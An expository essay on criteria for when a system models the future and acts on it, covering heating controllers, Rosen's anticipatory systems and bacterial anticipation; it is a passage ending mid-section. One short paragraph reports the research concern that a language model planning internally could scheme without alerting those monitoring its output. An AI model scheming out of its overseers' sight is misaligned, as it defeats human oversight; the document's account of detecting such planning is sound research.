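# Minimal criteria for when a system models the future and acts on it

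## Reactive control and predictive control

Some systems respond only to present conditions, while others prepare for future ones. Both kinds occur among heating controllers, bacteria, plants and neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour comes from training rather than hand-written rules. The hard cases are similar across these examples. Two systems both act before a change arrives, but perhaps only one of them represents the change, meaning that something inside it stands for the coming event and leads to the action. Telling them apart requires evidence other than the timing of the action.

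### Feedback and feedforward

The basic vocabulary comes from control engineering, where a controller is any device that acts on something else, such as a room or a refinery, to hold a quantity near a target. Feedback control corrects an error after measuring it. *Biological Prescience* (Deans, 2021), a review of anticipation in organisms without brains, describes this as a closed loop, in which a measured error drives the next correction. A thermostat works this way, and on the traditional account homeostasis, the body's regulation of its own internal state, does too.

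Feedforward control acts on a measured disturbance, or on a cue to one, before the disturbance causes an error. In many water-based heating systems, for example, the controller sets the heating power from the outdoor temperature, using a fixed "heating curve". *Reducing Building Heat Demand Through Intelligent Control* (Schilt, Meister and Schuetz, 2026) simulates a house where the power falls linearly from a set value at 0°C outside to zero at 12°C. Cold air outside therefore raises the heating before the rooms have had time to cool. The rule has no term for sunshine or for heat from the people indoors, so it can overheat a house on a bright winter day.

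Schilt and colleagues call such controllers reactive, even though they act before the error occurs. A controller is reactive if it produces its action by applying a fixed rule to present or past input, with no state that stands for a later event. "Feedforward" refers to the timing of the action, so a device can be both feedforward and reactive. Anticipation, meaning preparation for an event before it occurs, by whatever mechanism, is also a matter of timing. A purely reactive device can therefore anticipate an event if some present signal reliably precedes it.

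### A room before a cold front

A hypothetical case shows how misleading timing can be. A room stays at 20°C until a cold front arrives, then loses 2°C an hour. Its heater adds 2°C an hour, just enough to cancel the loss, but the heat takes 30 minutes to reach the room.

Suppose a thermostat set to 19°C controls a room's heater. The room cools to 19°C in half an hour and the thermostat starts the heater, but the warmth takes another half-hour to arrive, and by then the room has cooled to 18°C. Even a thermostat set to 20°C would let the room fall to 19°C, because it cannot start the heater before the cooling starts.

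A barometer allows the heater to start earlier. Air pressure drops ahead of the front and, in this example, reaches a certain level 30 minutes before the front arrives. A switch that closes at that level starts the heater, the warmth reaches the room at the same time as the cold, and the temperature stays at 20°C. The switch has one condition and one action, and it contains no model of the room. This is cue-triggered preparation, in which a present signal sets off the response suited to the event that usually follows.

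The last controller takes the same barometer reading, but when the pressure passes the mark, it simulates the room under several heating schedules. At each step, it calculates the next temperature from the present one by adding the heater's warmth and subtracting the heat lost to the front. If the heater starts at once, the simulated room stays at 20°C. Waiting 10 minutes lets it fall to about 19.7°C, waiting 20 minutes to 19.3°C, and waiting 30 minutes to 19°C. The controller selects the schedule that keeps the room closest to 20°C and starts the heater immediately.

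That evening, the barometer switch and the simulating controller start the heater at the same minute and hold the room at 20°C, so an observer with a thermometer and a view of the heater could not tell them apart. The difference appears only when someone replaces the heater with one that has a delay of 10 minutes instead of 30.

| Controller | Heater with a 30-minute delay | Heater with a 10-minute delay |
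|---|---|---|
| Thermostat at 19°C | starts 30 minutes after the front; room falls to 18°C | starts 30 minutes after the front; room falls to 18.7°C |
| Barometer switch | starts 30 minutes before the front; room stays at 20°C | starts 30 minutes before the front; room rises to 20.7°C |
| Simulating controller | starts 30 minutes before the front; room stays at 20°C | starts 10 minutes before the front; room stays at 20°C |

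With the new heater, only the simulating controller starts 20 minutes later than before. The thermostat's room gets a little warmer because of the new heater, but the thermostat still switches at 19°C.

The simulating controller adjusts to the new delay only if its simulation includes that delay, either because someone enters it or because the controller measures it and corrects its own figures. Otherwise, it starts the heater at the old time and overheats the room, as the switch does. A system that fails to adjust may therefore have no model, or its model may just be out of date.

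### Policies, world models and planning

In reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns from rewards, a policy is the rule that maps what a system has observed to what it does. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, write it as a function that takes a history and a goal and returns an action. All three heating controllers have a policy. The term covers any implementation of the rule, from a look-up table that stores an action for every possible history of inputs to a long computation.

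A world model is internal information sufficient to predict the environment's next state from its present state and an action. In the notation of Richens and colleagues, the environment's transition function is P(s′ | s, a), the probability that state s′ follows when a system takes action a in state s. Any approximation of that function with bounded error is a world model. For the heated room, the state is the temperature, the time left until the front arrives and how long the heater has been running, and the action is having the heater on or off.

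Such a model can be very small. *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, stresses that a world model need not reproduce the world in full detail, only the aspects that suffice for useful prediction and control. The one that Schilt and colleagues gave their controllers is a single equation:

C × (rate of change of indoor temperature) = H × (outdoor temperature − indoor temperature) + heating power + c × sunlight

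Here C is the heat the building stores per degree, H is the rate at which it leaks heat, and c is the share of sunlight that becomes indoor heat. The researchers fitted all three to three months of data from a more detailed simulated house.

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, use "world model" more narrowly, for a representation of the present state alone, and leave the effects of actions to future work. Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner whose network represents the robot's position on a floor plan. This usage suits research on what networks encode, but planning requires predicting the effects of actions, such as turning left, and the robot's position on a floor plan is not enough to predict them.

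Planning means choosing an action by forming possible courses of action and evaluating their predicted consequences. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) splits this into three conditions that a researcher can check separately: the system forms plans, it evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and the plans influence its actions. Under these conditions, the system can predict consequences by any method and does not need a separate, purpose-built world model.

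Engineers have built this kind of planning into heating systems and call it model predictive control. In Schilt and colleagues' simulation, the controllers compute a heating plan for the next 12 hours every 10 minutes. They choose the plan that minimises a cost function, which scores how bad a predicted outcome is. They carry out only the first step, read the indoor temperature, and compute again. Predictive control therefore includes a feedback loop, because each new reading corrects the starting point of the next prediction.

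### Three questions for any system that acts early

The heating example suggests three questions to put to a bacterium, a slime mould or a neural network that seems to prepare for something:

- Does some internal state carry information about a later event?
- Does that state cause the action?
- Would the action change if the predicted outcome, or its value, changed?

Each calls for its own kind of evidence, because a system can give a yes to one and a no to another.

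Recording a system's internal state is enough to find information about a later event. A researcher reads the state on many occasions and checks whether it predicts the event. In a neural network, researchers usually do this with a probe, a simple classifier trained to read a given piece of information from the network's internal activity. The simulating controller would pass this test easily, since its memory holds predicted temperatures. The barometer switch would pass too, because anyone who finds its contact closed can predict a cold front within half an hour. Even the thermostat's closed contact predicts that warmth will reach the room 30 minutes later. Information about later events is therefore easy to find, even in simple systems. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) makes the same point about language models with the example of a model that only ever writes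 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. Such a model needs no planning, yet a probe could probably read many of its future outputs from its present activity.

To find out whether a state causes the action, someone has to change the state and see whether the action changes. If someone holds the barometer's contact open, the heater stays off, so the contact does cause the action. If a display on the wall showed the forecast but was connected to nothing, a recording of the display would predict the front perfectly, but smashing the display would not affect the heating. Li and colleagues describe how a network could similarly contain a model that doesn't affect its output. Its internal activity might divide into two parts, one of which contains a faithful model of the world, while the later stages that produce the output use only the other part.

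The intervention succeeded on a network that Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. They found one neuron whose activity tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. The network wrote negative text when they fixed the neuron at zero and positive text when they fixed it at one. This neuron tracks the present mood of a review rather than a later event, but going from reading a neuron's activity to fixing its value is the same step in both cases.

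Evidence that a model represents a future output doesn't always come with evidence that it uses that representation. In *Where's the Plan?* (2026), Ma and Rui studied language models completing rhyming couplets. In the largest model of each of three families, a probe could read the coming rhyme from the activity at the end of the first line. The researchers then replaced that activity with activity from a couplet with a different rhyme, and only one model, Gemma-3-27B, substantially changed its rhyme to match. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) includes both representation and use in its definition of planning. A model counts as planning for a later word only if an internal feature encodes that word and influences the output that leads to it.

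Testing for outcome sensitivity, the property that an action changes when its consequences or their value change, requires altering the consequences. Recording the state or intervening on it doesn't show why it leads to one action and not another. The barometer switch's contact carries information about the front and causes the heating, but the heater still starts 20 minutes too early when the delay is shortened. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) describes a more extreme version of the heater swap, in which someone alters the heater so that it cools the room. An existing thermostat would not adapt, but its designers would have built a different one if they had known about the change. Kenton and colleagues therefore treat the thermostat together with its creation process as sensitive to outcomes, but not the thermostat alone. The same reasoning applies to the barometer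 switch, whose well-chosen mark reflects an engineer's earlier prediction about heaters and fronts.

A separate manipulation is to change the value of an outcome, which Schilt and colleagues did in a study concerned with energy bills. They ran two predictive controllers for six simulated days on the same house with the same internal model, and changed only the cost function. The controller that penalised departures from the target temperature ran the heater at its full 10 kW several times and had a typical error of 0.30°C. The controller that penalised heating power never exceeded 7.1 kW and had a typical error of 0.82°C, but it used slightly more energy in total, 603 kWh against 590. Schilt and colleagues suggest that this happened because its formula squares the power at each step, which penalises short peaks disproportionately. An action can therefore depend on the value of its outcomes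 even when an observer who relies on the controller's description is wrong about which outcomes have value for it.

Changing the consequences of a system's actions is also an imperfect test of prediction, because behaviour can adapt to new consequences through slow correction instead. Suppose the barometer switch had a mechanism that moved its mark slightly after every overheated evening. After enough evenings, it too would start the new heater later, without ever simulating a room. To tell correction from prediction, a researcher has to look at how quickly the behaviour changes or examine the system's internal workings again.

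### Why the answer matters

In biology, the distinction affects which experiments researchers think to run. According to Deans, biologists routinely assume that a poorly understood response is reactive, and so do not look for a signal that comes before the need. The stomach, for instance, secretes enzymes before food arrives, but testing for this would seem illogical to someone who assumed that secretion was a reaction to food. The opposite mistake is to assume that any response called "anticipatory" involves a predictive model. The theoretical biologist Robert Rosen reserved the term "anticipatory system" for a system containing a model of itself that runs faster than real time, whereas Deans also applies "anticipatory" to *Escherichia coli*, a gut bacterium that prepares for low oxygen when it meets warmth. The mechanism matters in practice when the environment changes. If a cue no longer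 precedes the event, an organism with an inherited link between the cue and a response will keep responding wrongly until evolution or some other process alters the link. An organism that predicted the consequences of its responses could adjust as soon as its predictions changed.

The problem is harder with trained neural networks, because nobody wrote their mechanism down. Schilt and colleagues know that their controllers contain a model of the house because they built it in. Bush and colleagues could not assume the same of the network they studied, which plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and solves it better when given extra computation. That behaviour could come from planning, or from many learned rules of thumb that resemble planning in the puzzles tested. As with the barometer switch, the difference may not show until conditions differ from those in training. Li and colleagues argue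 that disputes about world models are often really about whether good performance will carry over to cases outside the test.

Another reason is safety. Hanna and Ameisen warn that a language model that plans internally, without writing the plan out, could scheme without alerting the people or programs that monitor its output. Ma and Rui add that standard behavioural tests may underestimate how much a model can plan this way.

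## Rosen's definition of an anticipatory system and its rivals

Robert Rosen gave the best-known definition of an anticipatory system. In *Anticipatory Systems* (Rosen, 2012), which he wrote in 1979 and first published in 1985, he defines it as a system that contains a predictive model of itself, its environment or both, and that changes its present state in accord with what the model predicts for a later time. The definition leaves open how much a system must contain to have a model, and what makes a change "in accord with" a prediction.

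Rosen contrasts this with a stricter idea, a system whose present behaviour depends on the future itself. Scientists had refused to study such systems because a later event would have to cause an earlier one. A predictive model avoids this problem because the prediction exists in the present, and a system with a good model behaves in many ways as if it could respond to the future. Rosen sets aside the model's quality and origin, so a system that acts on a poor prediction is still anticipatory.

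### A system, a model and effectors

*Anticipation and dynamics* (Nadin, 2009) traces Rosen's idea of an anticipatory system to a talk on planning that he gave in 1972 to a think tank of political scientists, economists and journalists. The scheme he developed resembles a planning office. It consists of a system S, a model M of that system, and effectors E, the means by which M can change S. M has to run faster than S, so that M's state at any moment corresponds to a state that S will reach later. The scheme also divides states into acceptable and unwanted ones. While M stays among the acceptable states, the effectors do nothing. When M enters an unwanted state, they act on S to keep it from reaching the corresponding state.

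For example, a reservoir might stand at 6 metres, rise by 1 metre an hour during a flood, and need to stay at or below 9 metres. A model that runs ten times faster than the reservoir simulates three hours of flooding in 18 minutes, when its simulated level reaches 9 metres. The real water has then reached only 6.3 metres, which leaves 2 hours and 42 minutes to act. The effector opens a gate that releases 1 metre an hour, and the level holds steady.

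The effector has changed the system by opening the gate, but M still describes a reservoir with its gates closed. If M starts again from the real level of 6.3 metres, its simulated water level passes 9 metres again after 16 minutes, and the effector opens an unnecessary second gate. The real level then falls by a metre an hour while M continues to forecast a flood. To avoid this, M has to include the gates and predict what opening them will do, which brings it close to a world model.

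Including the gates does not solve the problem permanently, because effectors have side effects. According to Nadin, Rosen's thinking about planning centred on what he called the "Principle of Function Change", the idea that one structure can have several functions at the same time. The gate that lowers the reservoir also sends water into the valley below, and the flow may widen the outlet until it releases more than the figure used in M. Frequent measurements of the real level would give each prediction a fresh starting point, but the outlet figure would stay wrong unless something also revised the model.

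### The modelling relation

Rosen defines what makes one thing a model of another by a "modelling relation" with three steps. Encoding translates an observed state of a natural system into the terms of a formal system, such as numbers. Inference derives new statements by the formal system's rules. Decoding translates the result back into a statement about the natural system. The formal system is a model if these steps give the same result as the natural system's own causal process.

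Stepp and Turvey (2009), in *On strong anticipation*, illustrate the relation with a ball in flight that lands 5 metres away after 0.72 seconds. Ignoring air resistance, such a ball leaves the ground at about 3.53 metres a second upwards and 6.94 metres a second forwards. Recording those speeds is the encoding. The inference uses Newtonian mechanics to get the numbers 5 and 0.72 from the two speeds. The decoding turns those numbers into where and when someone could catch the ball. A fielder who used this method would need some form of all three steps inside him to predict a flight that happens outside him.

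None of this requires backward causation. The fielder uses only the state of the ball at the start, and his prediction exists before the ball lands. If a gust of wind carries the ball away, he still runs to the predicted spot because he is acting on the prediction. *Robert Rosen's anticipatory systems* (Louie, 2010), an introduction for general readers, likewise concludes that such systems do not violate causality.

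Rosen's examples show that he counted very simple mechanisms as models. One is forward activation in a chain of chemical reactions, where enzymes convert a first substance into a second, the second into a third, and so on. In some chains the first substance also speeds up the last enzyme. When a large amount of the first substance arrives, the last enzyme is already working faster by the time the material reaches it, so the next-to-last substance does not pile up. Rosen treated the present level of the first substance as a prediction of the later level of the next-to-last one, and the chemical link between them as the model. This is cue-triggered preparation. Read this way, his definition also covers the barometer switch in the previous section and many other systems that never compare possible actions.

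### When a prediction is a cause

Theorists often write the definition as an equation:

S(t + 1) = F(S(t), M(t + 1))

Here S(t) is the state of the system at time t, M(t + 1) is its prediction of its own next state, and F is the rule that combines them. In *Some Foundational Issues Concerning Anticipatory Systems* (2002), the cognitive scientist Ron Chrisley starts from this equation and adds that it must capture causal dependence, not just describe the system, so that the prediction is one of the causes of the next state.

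A cup of coffee shows why the condition matters. Suppose its excess over room temperature, S(t), falls by a tenth every minute. We can define M(t + 1) as 0.9 × S(t) and then write the next state as 0.45 × S(t) + 0.5 × M(t + 1). An excess of 60 degrees gives 27 + 27 = 54, which is correct. The coffee now fits the equation, and the same rewriting works for any system whose next state follows from its present one by a fixed rule. Yet no part of the coffee holds the prediction, so nobody could change M without changing the temperature. Chrisley makes the general point that a stone does not become an anticipatory system because someone decides to see it as one. In the fielder's case, a misleading cue could change his prediction without changing the ball's flight, and he would run somewhere else.

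Chrisley also revises the equation to describe real predictors better. A prediction has two times, the time when the system makes it and the time it concerns. A person can anticipate 25 December on the 23rd and again on the 24th, and the second prediction may take the first into account. Most systems also receive input that depends partly on their own output. To predict its next input, such a system has to predict what it will do and how the environment will respond. The reservoir model that ignored its own gates failed for this reason. A system's complete model of itself would also have to include that model, a model of that model, and so on without end. Chrisley considers only systems whose self-models omit this regress.

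It is harder to say what makes a state a prediction rather than a report on the present. Chrisley first looks at how the state is used. If it makes someone hold out a hand in the right position to catch a ball, then, other things being equal, it is an anticipation that a ball will soon pass. He then considers what determines the content of such a state. The content can't be whatever caused the state, because the predicted event did not cause it and may never happen. Another possibility is that evolution determines the content. Suppose a state of an animal's nervous system has survived in the species because, in the animal's ancestors, it occurred ten seconds before a predator attacked. That history could give the state a content about the future, and it would allow for error, since the state could occur when no predator was coming.

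But an observer could describe the same state as representing that a predator is now ten seconds away. Chrisley suspects that the choice between the two descriptions may make no difference, though he leaves the question open. It makes no obvious difference for the reaction chain with forward activation. The level of the first substance is a present fact with a reliable consequence, and the enzyme responds in the same way under either description. The choice matters more for a system that can predict different futures from the same present, depending on how it acts. The reservoir controller might hold one forecast for an open gate and another for a closed one, and a representation of the present water level cannot replace both.

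### Organisms and machines

Rosen also held that organisms differ in kind from machines, and that anticipation is part of the difference. In *On Information and Complexity* (1985), he calls a system simple, or a mechanism, if it can be described completely in Newtonian terms, with a fixed set of states and laws that determine how each state changes. He calls every other system complex, and argues that an anticipatory system has to be complex.

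Rosen's case that complex systems are possible starts from rates of change. Let x and z be the amounts of two substances in a cell. An experimenter can ask how a small increase in each would alter the rate at which x changes. If that rate follows a single law, say x × z, the effect per unit increase in x is z, and the effect per unit increase in z is x. A unit increase in z then raises the first effect by 1, and a unit increase in x raises the second by 1. These two numbers must be equal if a single law governs the rate. If the effects were instead z and 2x, the numbers would be 1 and 2, so no single law could produce both effects. Rosen points out that such agreement is a very special condition, and proposes that organisms do not in general meet it. Dynamical equations could then describe an organism only approximately and for a while, as a flat map describes a small part of the globe.

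The step from complexity to anticipation is less secure. Rosen links anticipation to final causes, Aristotle's term for the purposes for which things happen, and observes that Newtonian descriptions cannot include them. But his own account of prediction makes final causes unnecessary, because the prediction is a present state that causes the action in the ordinary way. In forward activation, for example, chemists can describe the whole chain of reactions with ordinary rate equations. Rosen's classification makes any chain that can be described this way a mechanism, although he offers this one as an example of anticipation.

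Engineered controllers are a more direct counterexample. The predictive heating controllers in the previous section contain a model of a house and use its predictions to choose their actions, so they satisfy the 1985 definition while running on ordinary computers. A defender of Rosen could reply that engineers supplied both the model and the purpose. That does distinguish a controller from a bacterium, but the definition has no requirement about where the model comes from.

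Mihai Nadin defends the divide between organisms and machines on other grounds in his essay for the 2012 edition of *Anticipatory Systems*. He argues that machines that follow algorithms need unambiguous representations and can deal only with what is regular and repeated, whereas organisms cope with ambiguity and act in situations that never recur. He points to oil spills and financial crises, which people can model afterwards but cannot accurately predict. These examples are weak evidence about machines, because people failed to predict the events too and Rosen's definition does not require predictions to be accurate.

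Rosen's later and more mathematical argument concerns life in general. In Nadin's summary, it starts from the claim that organisms are exactly those material systems that are "closed to efficient causation", meaning roughly that an organism itself produces everything that drives its processes, such as the enzymes that build its parts. Rosen concluded that organisms must have models that no computer can run. Dominique Chu and Weng Kin Ho argued in 2006 that his central proof was invalid, and Louie, a former student of Rosen's, defended it the following year. In 2009 Matteo Mossio, Giuseppe Longo and John Stewart wrote a computable version of Rosen's closure in a formal language whose functions can apply to themselves. If they are right, closure alone does not make organisms uncomputable. Researchers can use the 1985 definition without settling this dispute, which is about what life is.

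### Anticipation without an evident model

Stepp and Turvey make the opposite objection to the definition. They doubt that anticipation needs a model at all. They return to the example of the fielder and suggest that real fielders may run so that the ball's image keeps rising at a constant speed, without predicting where the ball will land.

This calculation ignores air resistance and the fielder's height. Suppose the ball moves forwards at speed u and lands after time T. At time t its height is (g/2) × t × (T − t), where g is the acceleration due to gravity, and its horizontal distance from the landing point is u × (T − t). For a fielder already standing at the landing point, the tangent of the angle at which he looks up is the height divided by the distance, or g × t / (2u), which grows at a constant rate. If he stands too close to the batter, the growth speeds up, and if he stands too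 far back, it slows down. He can therefore reach the ball by moving so that the tangent keeps growing at a constant rate, without working out where or when the ball will land.

The fielder is using feedback control because he corrects a measured error. It looks like prediction because the quantity he corrects already carries information about the landing point. An experimenter could tell the two methods apart by hiding the ball halfway through its flight. A fielder who had predicted the landing point could keep running to it, while one who relied on the image would have nothing to guide him.

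Daniel Dubois called the two sides of this contrast weak and strong anticipation. In weak anticipation, a system computes its present state partly from future states that a model predicts. In strong anticipation, the possible future states come from the system itself rather than from a model. The names are easy to misread because the "weak" kind is the one with an explicit model. Stepp and Turvey's standard example of weak anticipation is the Kalman filter, an estimation method that predicts the next state from an explicit model and corrects the model with measurements.

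One of Dubois's equations for strong anticipation has the next state on both sides:

x(t + 1) = a × x(t) × (1 − x(t + 1))

Solving for x(t + 1) removes the present step's apparent dependence on its own outcome and gives x(t + 1) = a × x(t) / (1 + a × x(t)), an ordinary rule that uses only the present state. As with the coffee, we can't tell what causes what from the form of an equation. Chrisley limits his own analysis to weak anticipation because he wants causal explanations.

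Stepp and Turvey's version of strong anticipation is more physical. They define anticipating as running ahead: one part of a system follows the path that another part will take later. Their main example is anticipating synchronisation, which the physicist Henning Voss described in 2000. One system, x, drives another, y, and nothing passes back from y to x. Writing x′ for the rate of change of x, the equations are:

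x′(t) = −a × x(t) + f(x(t − T))

y′(t) = −a × y(t) + f(x(t))

Both systems decay at the rate a, which is positive, and both receive a signal from x through the same function f. The difference is that x receives its own signal after a delay T, whereas y receives it at once. To see what follows, define the gap D(t) = y(t) − x(t + T), which compares y now with x a time T later. The first equation, moved forward by T, becomes:

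x′(t + T) = −a × x(t + T) + f(x(t))

Subtracting this from the equation for y cancels the two f terms and leaves D′(t) = −a × D(t). The gap therefore shrinks exponentially:

D(t) = D(0) × exp(−a × t)

If a is 1 per second, less than 1% of the original gap remains after five seconds, and from then on y almost exactly equals the value x will have a time T later. The result holds even if x is chaotic, meaning that tiny differences in its starting state soon produce very different behaviour. Stepp and Turvey reproduce measurements from two lasers that Sivaprakasam and colleagues coupled in this way in 2001. The brightness of the receiving laser changed before that of the laser driving it.

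The effect occurs because the signal that will act on x after the delay already exists, and y receives it sooner. If something outside the system jolts x, y does not anticipate it, and a gap opens between them that then closes at the same rate as before. The lead is limited to T because the signal needed for a longer lead does not exist yet.

It is debatable whether y really lacks a model. Its equation is a copy of x's with the delay taken out, so y works through the same dynamics earlier, much as Rosen's M does. Stepp and Turvey describe a second arrangement that seems to avoid copying:

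x′(t) = f(x(t))

y′(t) = g(y(t)) + k × (x(t) − y(t − T))

Here y compares its own past state with the present state of x and corrects the difference with strength k. Stepp and Turvey stress that g need not be the same function as f, but a g that differs from f on the states x passes through could give at most an approximate lead. If y ran exactly T ahead of x, its past state would always equal x's present state, so the correction would be zero. The two systems would then pass through the same states at the same rates, which requires g to equal f on those states.

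The disagreement is partly about the word "model". Stepp and Turvey note that anticipation occurs even in the self-regulation of organs and cells, and take this as a reason to doubt that it always depends on internal models. Rosen concludes from the same observation that models exist at every level of biology, from molecules up. Both sides could accept the same account of the lasers and still disagree about whether to call y a model.

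Nothing in the laser experiment uses y's lead over x. An engineer could connect y to a shutter that protects a camera from bright flashes of x, so that y causes the shutter to close before each flash. The shutter would still close if someone replaced the camera with one that flashes could not damage. The arrangement would therefore meet Chrisley's causal condition without being sensitive to the value of the outcome.

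### Predictive information and its cost

Another approach drops the word "model" and measures how much a system's state reveals about what comes next. Predictive information, in this sense, is the mutual information between the present state of a system, s, and its future input, x:

I(s; x) = Σ p(s, x) × log₂ [p(s, x) / (p(s) × p(x))]

The sum runs over all combinations of state s and future input x, where p(s, x) is the probability of a combination, and p(s) and p(x) are the separate probabilities of the state and the input. The result, in bits, is zero if the state and the future input are independent, and it is higher the more that knowing the state narrows down the input.

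Carrying information about the future is far too weak a criterion for anticipation. The mutual information between two Gaussian (bell-shaped) quantities with correlation r is −½ × log₂(1 − r²). If successive outdoor temperatures are Gaussian with a correlation of 0.9, an accurate thermometer's current reading carries −½ × log₂(0.19), or about 1.2 bits, about the next temperature. Knowing that reading reduces the typical error in a guess at the next temperature by more than half. But the thermometer has no model and prepares for nothing, and its reading is predictive only because the weather changes slowly.

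A stricter measure would count only the information about the future that a system's state adds to the present input. The thermometer would score zero, because anyone who already knows the present temperature learns nothing more from it. But a device that merely stored the previous reading could score above zero whenever temperatures tended to keep rising or falling, even if it had no way to use that reading to choose an action.

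Predictive information has proved more useful for studying the energy that prediction requires. In *Thermodynamics of Prediction*, Susanne Still and colleagues (2012) considered a system that exchanges heat with its surroundings while a changing signal drives it. They compared the system's information about the present signal with its information about the next one. The difference is memory that does not help to predict. They proved that each bit of this memory corresponds to an average of kT × ln 2 of wasted work when the signal changes, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is now the absolute temperature.

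Suppose a noisy sensor's state has a correlation of 0.9 with the present signal, and each signal has a correlation of 0.9 with the next. If each signal depends only on the one before, the sensor's correlation with the next signal is 0.81. The sensor then holds about 1.2 bits about the present signal and 0.77 about the next, so 0.43 bits of its memory are useless for prediction. At room temperature, that wastes about 1.2 × 10⁻²¹ joules per step, less than a fiftieth of the energy a cell gets from one molecule of ATP, its main fuel. Still and colleagues conclude that a system that remembers its surroundings and works with maximum efficiency must be predictive. Here, "predictive" means only that the memory carries information about the next signal, as the thermometer's does.

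Becker, Mugler and ten Wolde (2015) applied similar ideas to the signalling networks in cells, where proteins pass information from the surface to the interior. In *Optimal Prediction by Cellular Signaling Networks*, they calculated which responses to past signals best predict future ones. If the next signal depends only on the present one, a single layer of reactions that averages out noise is enough. For signals with longer patterns, networks with several layers do better. They can extrapolate from the signal's rate of change when noise is low, and use past values that correlate strongly with future ones when noise is high.

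Cells must also supply the proteins and fuel that such networks use. In *Trade-offs between cost and information in cellular prediction* (2023), Tjalma and colleagues, from the same group, found that the most predictive bits about the past take prohibitive amounts of these resources to obtain. When resources are limited, the best network therefore generally stores some information that is less useful for prediction but takes fewer resources to obtain. They applied the theory to the network that steers *Escherichia coli* towards food and found that its way of weighing recent against earlier concentrations is optimal for predicting how the concentration will change next. A fixed chain of reactions can do this weighing, so the bacterium can do it optimally without comparing possible movements or their results.

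## Bacteria and yeast that prepare for a change before it comes

*Escherichia coli* lives in the intestines of mammals and in water, sediment and soil. When an animal swallows the bacterium, its surroundings warm to 37°C at once, but the oxygen runs out only later, as the bacterium moves down into the gut. Warmth could therefore serve as a cue for low oxygen. In 2008, the biologists Ilias Tagkopoulos, Yir-Chung Liu and Saeed Tavazoie tested whether *E. coli* responds to warmth in this way.

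A bacterium that reacted only to oxygen would keep its oxygen-burning metabolism running until the oxygen fell, and would then lose time making the proteins it needs to live without it. If *E. coli* instead starts switching to life without oxygen when it gets warm, warming it in well-oxygenated liquid should change its gene activity in much the same way as removing the oxygen.

### Warmth and low oxygen

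The researchers grew *E. coli* under controlled temperature and oxygen levels. They warmed some cultures from 25°C to 37°C, removed the oxygen from others, and measured changes in gene activity across the genome. They then correlated the changes from the two treatments, gene by gene. A correlation of 1 would mean the treatments changed the activity of all the genes in exact proportion, and 0 would mean the changes had no linear relation.

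The cells' responses to warming and to losing oxygen had a correlation of 0.39. The response to losing oxygen had a correlation of only −0.06 with the response to ultraviolet light and 0.11 with the response to osmotic stress, in which a concentrated solution draws water out of the cell. A general alarm response to any disturbance is therefore unlikely to explain the overlap between warming and oxygen loss. A correlation of 0.39 means that one response accounts for only about 15% of the variation in the other. Even so, the warmed cells turned down their genes for aerobic respiration, which uses oxygen, and turned up those for a protein complex that *E. coli* prefers when oxygen is scarce. They did this with dissolved oxygen at 18%, when the change brought no immediate benefit.

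The link also ran the other way, with the removal of oxygen switching on heat-shock genes, which protect the cell against heat. In the gut the warming comes first, so this response cannot be preparation for it. Tagkopoulos and colleagues suggest that the bacterium uses the two signals together to confirm its present surroundings. On that reading, warmth may indicate that the bacterium is inside an animal now as much as that oxygen will soon be low. Chrisley found the same ambiguity in his predator example. Gene activity cannot resolve it, because the same genes would switch on under either reading.

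### Reversing the order

The two responses might overlap for purely chemical reasons, for example if the cell could not respond to warmth without also shutting down aerobic respiration. To test this, the researchers bred *E. coli* in an environment that reversed the natural pattern. Forty minutes after each warming, oxygen rose from zero to 21%, and 40 minutes after each cooling, it fell back to zero. The periods varied randomly in length, so the bacteria could not adapt to a fixed rhythm. In this environment, the natural response to warmth shuts down aerobic respiration just before oxygen becomes plentiful.

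The population's growth rate in warm, oxygen-rich conditions rose by more than 50% in under 100 generations. The evolved bacteria had their greatest advantage over their ancestors just after the oxygen rose. The correlation between the responses to warming and to oxygen loss fell from 0.53 in the ancestors to 0.19 in the evolved bacteria when measured 16 minutes after warming, and from 0.39 to 0.06 at 44 minutes.

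This rules out a fixed biochemical link, since *E. coli* can evolve to lose much of its low-oxygen response to warming. It does not show why the link existed, because selection would remove a harmful link whether it had once been useful preparation or only a side effect of shared regulation. Tagkopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that some unknown feature of the bacteria's natural environment, other than the journey into the gut, may have produced the link.

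The correlation also fell towards zero but not below it. Warmth now came before a rise in oxygen, so bacteria fully adapted to the new order would respond to warmth as they do to rising oxygen, making the correlation negative. The population lost the old link, but these figures provide no evidence that it gained the opposite one.

### A delay made from a decaying protein

Some cues come well before the event, and a cell that responds at once wastes resources. Tagkopoulos and colleagues used a computer simulation to show how a network of chemical reactions can delay the response. They started with cells that had random networks of genes and proteins, and let mutations add, remove and rewire the parts. A simulated cell gained energy if it had a particular enzyme while food was present, but making the enzyme used energy. Cells that gathered enough energy divided, and each new cell replaced the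 one with the least energy.

In one difficult environment, food came shortly after either of two signals, but not when both signals occurred together. For more than five million units of simulated time, no stable solution appeared. The network that eventually evolved had 31 links, of which only 11 were essential. When the first signal comes alone, it works like this:

1. While the signal is present, the cell makes a protein, here called A.
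2. A switches on the gene for B, an unfinished form of the enzyme. A also blocks the step that finishes B, so B builds up unused.
3. When the signal ends, the cell stops making A, and what remains of it breaks down quickly.
4. With A gone, the cell finishes B, and the enzyme is ready when the food arrives. The enzyme then shuts down the gene for B.

A separate protein does A's job for the second signal. If both signals arrive together, each changes the other's protein into an inactive form, so the cell does not start making B.

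The rate at which A decays sets the delay. Suppose the block lifts when A falls to a tenth of its starting amount. With a half-life of 5 minutes, that takes about 17 minutes, and with a half-life of 10 minutes, it takes about 33. A mutation that makes A more stable therefore adapts the cell to food that arrives later.

After the signal ends and before the food arrives, the stock of B carries information about the coming food. It also causes the response, because the cell makes the enzyme from B. But the network cannot use B to compare possible responses. If the food started arriving an hour later, the cell would keep finishing the enzyme at the old time until mutation and selection changed the network.

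### Lactose before maltose

The two-way link between warmth and oxygen made it hard to tell preparation from a response to current conditions. In *Adaptive prediction of environmental changes by microorganisms*, Mitchell, Romano and colleagues (2009) looked for one-way links instead. If one event regularly comes before another, the first should switch on the response to the second, but not the reverse.

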